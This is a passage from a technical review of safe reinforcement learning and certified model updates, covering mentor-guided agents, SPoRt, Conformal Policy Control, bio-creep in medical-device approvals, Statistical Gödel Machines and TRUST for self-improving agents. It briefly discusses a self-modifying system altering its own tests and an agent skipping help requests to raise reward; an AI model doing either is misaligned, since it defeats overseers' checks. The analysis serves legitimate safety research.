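
Suppose a robot with no initial safe set and no model of its environment reaches two doors. One leads to a shortcut it can use forever, and the other to a stairwell it can never leave. Nothing the robot has seen distinguishes them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Learning theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, or that someone resets it after each run. Their agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows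 what they would do in the current state.

Asking a mentor for help only occasionally is not enough to avoid catastrophe in general. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces T decisions and asks for help on a share of them that shrinks towards zero as T grows. They proved that, in the worst case, this agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe when T is large, even if the mentor never would.

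The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the right action in each independently, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in another. If the agent makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive advice, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Suppose the risk of a wrong action rises from zero at a section's edge to 1 in 20,000 at its middle. Each mistake then carries little risk, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million decisions is only about 1 in 77,000.

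Few questions suffice under two further conditions. First, the mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations. If π^m is the mentor's policy and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, then

| μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

A detour that the mentor recommends around a two-metre spill is thus almost as safe for a spill of 2.1 metres. Second, the mentor's policy must come from a known class simple enough to learn from examples. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of choices a class can produce.

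The algorithm keeps a running prediction of what the mentor would do. Before following the prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has already recommended that action in a state within distance ε. If not, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions small, and the distance check limits the risk of each one to Lε. Plaut and colleagues proved that as T grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks both fall to zero.

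The 2025 paper extends this to reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's without any resets, and the mentor need not be optimal. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues concede that this barely improves on constant supervision when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could help.

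They also point out that the agent must measure the distance between states perfectly. A robot that judged a wet floor to be close to a dry one would follow old advice when it should have asked for new advice. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an unsolved problem.

### Imposed and chosen exploration

An agent may explore because its training algorithm makes it do so, for instance through random moves or a bonus for uncertainty, even when this lowers the reward of the current run. It may also explore because the information is useful within the same run. For example, a robot with memory might check two aisles at the start of a shift to see which one is blocked.

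The methods above impose exploration on the agent. SafeOpt selects expanders, Colsafe-MDP sends the agent to uncertain states, and SOOPER rewards it for visiting them. Their safety checks also cover exploration that the agent chooses itself, because they apply to every action, whatever the reason for it. A robot that chose to look round a blind corner would face the same check as one that went there for a bonus. But like safety tests, the checks cover only the harms that engineers chose to measure. If the cost signal counted only collisions with shelves, a robot could still push against doors to find out which were unlocked.

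Plaut and colleagues also require their agent to ask for help whenever a state is unfamiliar, whether or not the answer would raise its reward. If the agent could choose when to ask, it might skip a question that slowed its deliveries.

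## Turning a risk threshold into a limit on policy change

CPO and other trust-region methods need a step limit η, which is a distance between probability distributions. A warehouse operator is more likely to know how many collisions are acceptable than what η should be. In two recent methods, the user states an acceptable risk, and the method computes how far the policy may move from a baseline the user already trusts. The performance threshold on harm therefore also limits how the policy changes.

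### How risk grows with the policy ratio

Let π₀ be the baseline policy and T the number of decisions in a run. Suppose that a new policy π makes no action more than α times as likely as the baseline does:

π(a | s) ≤ α · π₀(a | s) for every state s and action a.

The importance weight of a run is the product of T ratios of this kind, so it cannot exceed α^T. Adding up the probabilities of all runs τ that contain a violation gives

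Pr(violation | π) = Σ w(τ) · Pr(τ | π₀) ≤ α^T · Pr(violation | π₀).

Like off-policy evaluation, this calculation requires no model of the warehouse. If the baseline robot has a collision on 0.1% of shifts, α is 1.05, and a shift has T = 50 decisions, then α^T is about 11.5 and the new policy's risk is at most about 1.1%.

Turning the formula round gives the largest permissible cap:

α = (acceptable risk / baseline risk)^(1/T).

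An operator who accepts a rise from 0.1% to 1% can set α to 1.047 if a shift has 50 decisions, but only to 1.0023 if it has 1,000. Under the second limit, a robot that turned left at half of all junctions could now turn left at no more than 50.1% of them.

The bound is exact only in the extreme case where every action in every run with a collision became α times as likely. Suppose instead that a collision depends on one decision, such as whether to cut a blind corner, and the other 49 make no difference. With a cap of 1.05, the risk then rises from 0.1% to at most 0.105%. The formula still gives 1.1%, because it doesn't account for which decisions matter.

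### SPoRt: a bound before training starts

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) builds a training method on this bound. A violation can be a breach of any rule that a computer can check on a recorded run, such as "reach the loading bay within ten minutes without touching a shelf".

The method first measures the baseline's risk. Engineers run the baseline N times and count the k runs that break the rule. The upper bound ε₀ on the baseline's risk is the solution of

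Σ C(N, i) · ε₀^i · (1 − ε₀)^(N − i) = δ, with i running from 0 to k.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k violations or fewer if the true risk were ε₀. With no violations, the equation reduces to (1 − ε₀)^N = δ. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot's risk is at most 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 shifts without a collision.

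The user then states the highest acceptable risk, and the formula above gives α before any new policy exists. The bound covers every policy that respects the cap, including all those the robot tries during training. Because the only statistical estimate is the baseline's risk, trying thousands of policies does not increase the failure probability, whereas repeated safety tests would.

The last part of the method enforces the cap. At each decision, a neural network outputs a probability distribution over actions. An optimizer replaces it with the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, that stays within the cap, and the robot draws its action from the replacement. This takes milliseconds. The training algorithm, Projected PPO, learns from runs in which the robot always acted on the replacement distributions.

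SPoRt assumes that the distributions are bell curves. For a single quantity such as speed, let the baseline have mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the new policy m and σ. The largest ratio between them is

(σ₀/σ) · exp( (m − m₀)² / 2(σ₀² − σ²) ).

The new curve must be narrower than the old one, since a wider curve would make extreme speeds far more than α times as likely. Suppose the baseline's speed averages 1 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. With α capped at 1.05, the average can move by only about 0.01 metres per second. Doubling the baseline's standard deviation would double that distance. A baseline with more varied behaviour leaves more room for improvement because its safety record covers a wider range of actions.

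### How loose the bound was

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. To keep T small, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run length from 100 decisions to 21. A shorter maximum reduces the exponent but means that slow successes count as failures, so they chose the length that allowed the largest α.

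About 10,000 baseline runs gave an ε₀ of 0.9% with δ = 10⁻⁷. The researchers trained a policy under each cap, tested it on 1,000 runs, and used those runs to compute a second upper bound on its risk.

| Cap α | Bound before training | Bound from test runs | Average decisions to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | about 100% | about 2.5% | – |
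| 100 | none | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The baseline's figure in the third column is 2.5% because 1,000 runs support a weaker bound than 10,000, so the tests showed no clear rise in risk at any of these caps. The bound before training, however, rose elevenfold for a 2.1% reduction in the time taken, and it became useless at a cap of 1.25. At a cap of 100 the robot was 14.3% faster, but the formula gives a risk of about 10⁴⁰, which is not a valid probability. The evidence of safety at that cap comes entirely from the test runs, which require letting the new policy control the robot.

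Training under the cap also mattered. The researchers applied a cap of 100 to another policy only after it had been trained without regard for the hazard. This policy was 19.3% faster than the baseline, but its average path crossed the hazard and its violation rate rose substantially.

Cloete and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that its bound is loose, and they recommend the method for tasks with few decisions. Making decisions less often tightens the bound, but it also makes a robot slower to respond when a person steps into its path.

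### Setting the cap from calibration data

*Conformal Policy Control* uses records of actual harm to estimate how risk changes with the policy, instead of multiplying the baseline's risk by a worst-case factor. It considers an agent that sees a situation x, takes one action a, and incurs a loss between 0 and some maximum B. The user sets a limit d on the expected loss. The method has four steps:

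1. Run a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most d, and record its actions and losses. Set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. Train a new policy π₁ on the other records, by any method.
3. Define a family of blends of the two policies. Each blend gives action a a probability proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ). The smallest β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large β reproduces the new one.
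4. Starting from the smallest β, estimate each blend's expected loss by applying importance weights to the calibration records. Include one imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight. Stop at the first β whose estimate exceeds d, and use the one before it.

Choosing the boldest blend that looks safe would favour blends whose risk the data happen to understate. Stopping at the first failure prevents a bolder blend from passing later by luck, and the imaginary record accounts for the unseen next outcome.

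Suppose the robot chooses an aisle once per shift, and its loss is 1 if the shift includes a collision. The safe policy takes the fast aisle on 20% of shifts, and the new policy would take it on 90%. One fast shift in ten includes a collision, but no slow shift does. The safe policy's risk is therefore 2% and the new policy's is 9%. With a limit of 5%, the best blend would take the fast aisle on half of all shifts.

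The method has to find this from data. Suppose the calibration set holds 160 slow shifts and 40 fast ones, four of them with collisions. For a blend that takes the fast aisle on a share f of shifts, where f is at least 20%, each fast record has a weight of f/0.2 = 5f. The weights of the real records add up to 200, so the estimated risk is

(4 × 5f + 5f) / (200 + 5f).

The estimate reaches 5% when f is about 40%, so the robot stops short of the ideal 50%. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, it could go up to 49%.

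The robot then uses rejection sampling to choose actions from the blend. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π₁). If it rejects the action, it draws again. Here β is about 0.34, so the robot always accepts the slow aisle, accepts the fast one 7.5% of the time, and needs about six draws per choice. Drawing from the safe policy instead, with a matching acceptance rule, takes about two. With only two aisles, the robot could compute the blend directly, but rejection sampling is useful when there are too many possible actions to list, as with sentences or protein sequences. It also lets the user change d without retraining either policy.

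The theorem limits the expected loss to

d + max(d, B − d) · ξ,

where ξ is the average proportional change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. If B is 1, d is 5% and ξ is 2%, the guaranteed limit is 6.9%. The user would have to establish ξ separately, because the theorem does not supply a value. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which become impractical to compute once the data come from several successive policies. The paper's implementation treats the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so its reliability depends partly on the experiments.

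### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The medical experiment tested a related procedure from the same paper, which adjusts a confidence threshold instead of a policy. It used answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to about 4,850 medical questions. The procedure deleted the claims in which the model had the least confidence, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that a stricter setting never increases the loss, but raising the threshold can increase it here. If an answer contains ten claims, one of them false, deleting five true claims raises the false share from 10% to 20%.

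The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10% and averaged the results over 25 random divisions of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every limit, and the answers kept at least as many true claims as under two alternative methods, often many more. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged whether the reference answers supported each claim, so any errors in its judgements would affect these figures.

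The second experiment tested the full method on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the records it will learn from. It used three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. The researchers marked some records as infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of features, and set a 20% limit on choosing them. The method stayed within this limit while its predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were more accurate than without the limit. This may be partly due to the test's design, since infeasible records had much noisier labels.

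The third experiment imitated biomolecular design with artificial sequences of 32 symbols, in which certain neighbouring pairs were forbidden. A small language model proposed improvements to existing sequences and trained on the results for 20 rounds. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon contained forbidden pairs. Conformal Policy Control reduced this share, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Such a lenient limit makes sense when a failure only wastes a trial, but not when a failure could mean a collision with a person.

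In a further test on a two-dimensional optimization problem, the limit on violations was 40%. A standard constrained method exceeded it at all three settings tested. Adding Conformal Policy Control kept violations well below the limit, with similar or better rewards.

### An average over logs or a statement about one policy

Conformal Policy Control limits the expected loss averaged over all the calibration logs the user might have collected. SPoRt and the Seldonian safety tests instead guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the returned policy has a risk within the stated limit.

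Suppose a warehouse wants a collision risk of at most 5% per shift, with δ = 0.05, and runs each of two procedures on 100 possible logs.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the returned policies | 1% from 90 logs, 40% from 10 logs | 4.9% from 96 logs, 100% from 4 logs |
| Average risk | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Logs that lead to a risk above 5% | 10% | 4% |

Procedure A satisfies the averaged guarantee but not the high-probability one, and procedure B does the reverse. A company that calibrates robots separately in hundreds of warehouses might reasonably care about the average, since it determines the total number of collisions. But a single warehouse has only one log, and under procedure A it has a one-in-ten chance of installing a policy that causes a collision on 40% of its shifts.

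Either guarantee implies a weaker version of the other. If the average risk is at most d, the chance that a returned policy's risk reaches d/δ is at most δ. The warehouse would therefore need an average risk of at most 0.25% to be 95% confident that a policy's risk is below 5%. Conversely, if returned policies meet the 5% limit with 95% confidence, their average risk could be as high as 9.75%, because the remaining 5% of logs might produce policies that always collide.

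Conformal Policy Control's guarantee also averages over situations, so a robot that works mostly by day could stay within its risk limit overall but exceed it on every night shift.

### What both methods need

Both methods start from a safe policy. SPoRt measures that policy's risk, while Conformal Policy Control assumes the risk is within the limit and falls back on the policy if no blend passes. The user can raise d to make this assumption easier to satisfy, but that weakens the guarantee.

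Both also require the probability of each action under each policy. Like SPIBB, neither can introduce an action that the baseline never takes, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The environment must also stay the same, although SPoRt's theorem can allow for a change of known size. If no transition becomes more than 1.02 times as likely, the factor per decision in the first example rises from 1.05 to 1.071, and the bound after 50 decisions rises from 1.1% to 3.1%. But if a new forklift makes a previously impossible event possible, no finite factor covers it. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitoring for changes in the situations the agent meets and recalibrating when they occur.

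Conformal Policy Control assumes that the situations a robot faces come from the same distribution whichever policy is in control. That is plausible if the robot only chooses an aisle at the start of each shift. But when it makes many decisions, its policy can change the distribution, because choosing differently at one junction leads it to different junctions afterwards. Engineers could treat the whole shift as a single action, but the importance weights would then grow as quickly as they do in off-policy evaluation.

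## Keeping the guarantee over many updates

A safety test limits the chance of error in one decision, but a robot that keeps learning may need a new decision every week. The chance of error accumulates over successive updates, as it does over several candidates in one search. If each test has at most a δ chance of approving a bad policy, the chance of at least one bad approval in k tests is at most kδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 tests. If the tests were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, the chance of at least one bad approval in 20 tests would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. There are fewer opportunities for bad approvals when a learner proposes mostly good policies, but the guarantee must also hold for learners that don't.

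*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally put the chance of ever releasing a bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas's *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (2017) corrected this bound to kδ, which Thomas's dissertation had already given. With 20 rounds and δ = 5%, the bound rises from 10% to 100%. The true chance may be lower, but the rounds are not independent because they share training data, and Thomas noted that nobody had shown whether the smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ applies.

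### Losses that every test permits

Performance can also decline even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose the warehouse operator compares each candidate policy with the current one and tolerates a loss of up to two deliveries per shift at each update. The robot could go from 50 deliveries a shift to 48, then to 46, and reach 30 after ten updates.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same risk in diagnostic software that its maker keeps retraining. At each time step the maker proposes a new model, and an approval policy tests it on patient data collected after the proposal. The tests measure sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects)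 and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In the simulations, a change was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved.

One simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that dropped alternated from one model to the next. Each change was acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 40 changes would lower each by 25. Under a policy that compared each model only with the latest approved one, both measures fell well below their starting values.

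Comparing every model with the original prevents this, but it allows an update to a model far worse than the current one if the new model still beats the original. A robot that had improved from 50 deliveries to 70 could drop to 51 and pass. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. The policy that used the original as its reference did about as badly as approving everything because of this weakness.

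Feng and colleagues designed two policies that avoid both problems by comparing each candidate with every model approved so far. Their first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. They set the limit to 0.2 per 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of this limit until the test leaves the window. Without a window, the limit would gradually be used up until almost no later change could pass. But because the limit applies only within each window, ten consecutive windows can include two bad approvals on average.

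Their second policy limits bad approvals relative to the number of "benchmarks", which are models shown to be strictly better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark increases the company's allowance. If the policy counted approvals instead, a company could increase its allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

Both policies controlled bio-creep, but the resulting loss in performance depended on how the company improved its software. When the company retrained one model on a growing dataset, nearly all the approval policies ended up with similar results, since a slow policy could catch up later. When each proposal improved both measures by four points, the second policy's final model was on average four points worse than the final model under the simple policy based only on the latest model. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control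 errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. They suggested having experts review the software every couple of years and using an automatic policy for the updates in between.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets manufacturers update AI-enabled devices under a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The agency published its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued another final version in August 2025, which keeps the plan's three parts. Manufacturers may propose alternatives to these recommendations,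 but departing from an authorized plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

The 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This catches sudden drops and limits the total loss relative to the original, but it does not protect later improvements. With a tolerance of two deliveries, a robot that had improved from 50 deliveries to 70 could still fall to 48 in small steps. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative impact of all planned changes.

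A related rule limits drift from one product to the next. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, US law requires manufacturers to compare the new device with the version that was authorized before any changes were made under the plan. The changed version can become a reference for other products only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

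The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop the model. If a manufacturer intends to reuse the data, its plan should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about the data. The manufacturer must not put an update that fails its test into use, but may repeat the test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass. The guidance asks for a statistical plan for each change but does not set a maximum chance of error for the whole series of changes.

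### Dividing a fixed error budget

Comparing each policy with the original limits the loss in performance when the tests are correct, but mistaken approvals can still accumulate. Using fresh data for each test keeps its failure probability accurate, but these probabilities add up over many updates, so limiting their total requires making the individual probabilities smaller.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* does this for systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for complex systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test. In one version, the k-th test has a failure probability of

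α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The error probabilities allowed for each test, δ/[k(k + 1)] for the kth, never add up to more than δ, however many tests are run, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. Failed and interrupted tests count towards k, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

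The tests also prevent gradual decline, because a candidate must be strictly better than the current version. With probability at least 1 − δ, performance on the chosen measure never falls.

The smaller failure probabilities require more data, but the amount rises slowly. Suppose the robot's score is its deliveries per shift divided by 100, and a candidate truly adds five deliveries per shift. If the tests use Hoeffding's inequality, about 9,500 pairs of shifts are enough to give this candidate a 90% chance of passing the first test, about 20,000 for the hundredth and about 25,000 for the thousandth. From the first test to the thousandth, the failure probability shrinks by a factor of 500,000, while the amount of data needed less than triples. But even the first test needs a lot of data, and each later test needs a fresh set.

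Engineers with a fixed pool of test cases can draw a new random sample from it for each test. Wu and colleagues show that this gives valid results about the average over that pool, even if some cases come up again. These results don't show that an improvement carries over to cases outside the pool.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly changed the precision of a numerical calculation. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight examples, 76.5% of 2,000 runs had adopted at least one change that was not an improvement by the end of 40 rounds. In a separate experiment that trained an image classifier, the system adopted one new version and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate.

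### Limiting the share of bad updates

An operator who can tolerate an occasional bad update might instead limit the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for agents built on language models. These agents change their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows, but not the underlying model. The method, TRUST, counts an update as bad if it lowers the agent's average score by at least ε. It limits the expected value of

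(bad updates accepted) / (all updates accepted)

to at most q, and counts the ratio as zero if the agent accepts nothing. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a change to itself.
2. A language model reads the proposal and the history of earlier tests, and decides how much of the remaining error budget to spend on this test. This sets the test's failure probability, α.
3. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the new version is less than ε worse, much like the gambler in Ryu and colleagues' lower bound. The agent adopts the change as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α.
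4. The test's cost, α divided by one more than the number of updates accepted earlier, comes out of the budget.

Because of the division in step 4, every accepted update makes later tests easier to pass. If q = 0.3 is split equally over 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01. The gambler must then turn one unit into 100 for the first update to be accepted, but only into about 17 after five acceptances. The language model's advice affects which updates pass, but the guarantee holds even if the advice is bad.

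Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two language models. They did five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations of dataset and model. They compared TRUST with a greedy rule that accepts any update with a higher score, with PACE (a test that controls the error in each round separately), and with two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The table shows averages over the six combinations. In it, an accepted update counts as inferior if it fails to improve the score.

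| Method | Final gain, percentage points | Accepted updates that were inferior | Improvements accepted | Largest drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Gödel machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Gödel machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST cut the share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78% and had the highest average gain, though the greedy rule was only about one point behind. The 2.78% appears to come from two of TRUST's 30 runs, in which half and a third of the accepted updates were inferior. Controlling the share across rounds had a small advantage in gain over testing each round separately, but these results do not show that it leads to fewer bad updates, because PACE's rate was lower still.

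The Gödel machines accepted almost no updates, probably because the validation set had only 200 examples. Even if each test used all 200, with δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality and the schedule above would require a measured gain of 19 percentage points on the first test and 28 on the tenth.

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. The tests used ε = 0.10 and q = 0.30, so the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by ten points or more. It puts no limit on smaller losses. Eight updates that each lower the score by nine points would lower it by 72 points in total, and none would count as bad. Gao and colleagues need some tolerance to prove that TRUST eventually accepts nearly all improvements, but the tolerance makes gradual decline possible again because each test compares the new version only with the current one.

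The theorem also relies on an assumption about reused data. All 30 rounds draw on the same 200 validation examples, and the agent learns from the results, so later proposals may work better on those examples than on new ones. TRUST raises the standard of proof by β whenever an example may have appeared before. At the β = 0.01 used, the theorem assumes that reuse makes a bad update look at most two percentage points better than it is. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right β from data, so an operator who doesn't know how much reuse inflates the scores can't tell whether the 30% limit holds. In one of the six combinations, the share of inferior updates was 23% with β = 0, 10% with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03.

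### A limit on gates for self-modifying systems

A safety gate is any rule that accepts or rejects proposed changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates that sort changes by their features must eventually reject nearly everything. Suppose a gate gives each change a score, and safe changes score higher on average than unsafe ones. The separation Δ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The total risk budget B is the sum, over all N proposed changes, of the gate's chance of accepting an unsafe change. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the number of safe changes accepted is on average at most

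N · Φ( Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

With N = 1,000,000 and B = 1, the gate may accept an unsafe change with a probability of at most one in a million, so its threshold must lie 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. If Δ = 1, that threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about 87 in a million safe changes reach it. For 10,000 proposals, the formula gives about 33 accepted changes, so increasing the number of proposals 100-fold increases the number accepted less than threefold.

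Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier, a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The verifier accepts no unsafe changes, so it uses none of the risk budget. If it can certify half of all safe changes, it accepts 500,000 of a million proposals. Both totals assume that every proposal is safe, and they include safe changes that don't make the robot any better at its work.

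The figure of 87 depends strongly on the separation. By the same formula, a separation of 3 would let about 40,000 safe changes through, and a separation of 5 about 600,000, more than the verifier accepts. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, for which the formula gives fewer than two safe changes. The figure also depends on the budget. With a total of 1, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of a million unsafe proposals gets through. A budget of 0.05 would reduce the 87 to about eight.

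Engineers can increase the separation by collecting more data about each change. If one shift separates safe from unsafe policies by 0.1 standard deviations, the average of 2,500 independent shifts separates them by 5. The limit therefore applies to gates with a fixed amount of evidence per change. A statistical test with fresh data can avoid it, but testing a million policies at 2,500 shifts each would take 2.5 billion shifts.

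The verifier in the paper works by distance, much like SafeOpt's rule for certifying new settings. It starts from a controller known to be safe, with a margin m, such as the smallest gap between the robot and any shelf on the tested routes. Let L be the most that the robot's path can shift when its parameters move by one unit. Every controller within a distance of

r = m / L

is then safe on those routes. The verifier says nothing about routes outside the tested set.

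This verifier, too, accepts or rejects changes using one feature, their distance from the starting point. The limit does not apply to it because the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere in the features available to a gate, and no unsafe controllers lie within the certified distance. The advantage therefore comes from knowing m and L, and a classifier given m and L could use the same rule.

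The guarantee then depends on L. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adjusting 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin. All 50 random changes tested inside the resulting region were safe. But 50 successes are consistent with an unsafe rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence, and 92 of 100 changes outside the region were also safe.

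Sampling random directions is also a poor way to find the steepest one, because with this many parameters a random direction is almost at right angles to it. If perplexity changed linearly, the largest slope found in 100 random directions would typically be more than 100 times too small, so a fivefold margin would not be enough. A learning algorithm may well move in one of the steep directions, since it does not choose its direction at random. Scrivens describes the result as conditional on L, and reports unconditional guarantees from mathematical bounds only up to 17,408 parameters.

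The verifier's acceptance rate is also sensitive to the size of the changes. It is 50% only when the typical length of the random changes equals r. With 147,456 parameters, nearly all random changes of a given scale have almost the same length, so making them 1% larger would reduce the rate to less than one in ten million. Small changes pass easily but keep the system near its starting point. To move it farther, engineers have to certify a new starting point, with a new margin and a new L.

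### Limiting what the policy can represent

When fresh data are too expensive, engineers can safely reuse a test set if they limit how complex the policy may become as well as checking its test score. Scrivens cites the standard result that a classifier's accuracy on its training examples approaches its true accuracy at a rate of about √(h ln n / n), where n is the number of examples and h measures how flexible the classifier is. More flexible models can fit chance patterns in a dataset more closely.

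A simpler version of this result shows how the condition works. Suppose engineers can replay any policy on n recorded test scenes, with scores between 0 and 1, and b bits are enough to describe any policy the agent may adopt. There are then at most 2ᵇ such policies. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(true score) ≥ (test score) − √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

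for all of them at once. Further tests therefore use up no more of the error budget, even if the agent chooses each candidate after seeing every earlier result.

With 10,000 scenes and δ = 0.05, the allowance for error is 0.06 for policies of 100 bits, 0.19 for 1,000 bits and 0.59 for 10,000 bits. So an agent that is allowed to enlarge its own network or memory can invalidate the test without changing the data or the threshold. The second condition rejects any update that makes the policy larger than the chosen b bits, however well the new policy scores.

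For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, b is 16 million and the bound is useless. The condition is more practical if the agent may change only a few settings, such as the robot's top speed, following distance and choice of aisles. Even then, the condition doesn't help if the scenes stop being representative.

### When the test no longer fits the agent

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of tests require all the data to come from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking changed over time, so that an inferior model sometimes looked better than the current one, and both of their error-controlled policies performed poorly. In such a setting, it is unclear even what counts as a bad approval, because an update that looks harmful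 this month may be the best choice next month. The team recommends tracking the scores of all earlier proposals, including rejected ones, and checking that their order stays stable.

An agent can also cause the change. Feng and colleagues considered only software whose predictions do not affect the outcomes it predicts. This assumption may fail for a cancer blood test they describe, because a result can change what patients and doctors do next. A robot's policy always affects outcomes. If the robot starts avoiding an aisle, people may start walking there, and going back will then be more dangerous than earlier records suggest.

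The tested policy must be the one that goes into use. Wu and colleagues distinguish certifying a fixed version of a model from certifying the procedure that trains it. If the robot passes a test on Monday and keeps learning on the warehouse floor, the result does not cover the policy it uses on Tuesday. Certifying the learning procedure would require many independent training runs, and the result would describe their average, not the policy that one robot learns.

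A self-modifying system might also alter the test. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluation program, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that the system cannot change. Their guarantee assumes this protection works. Engineers may want to change the test, for example when the warehouse starts handling a new kind of load. They then need a separate argument that the new test is valid, and they must carry over the error budget already used.

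## Both definitions applied to language models

A language model is also a policy. The user's prompt is the situation, the model's response is the action, and a run usually lasts one exchange. Developers can collect a new model's responses before any user reads them. A safety test can then score those responses directly, so it needs no importance weights.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF.

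### Safe RLHF

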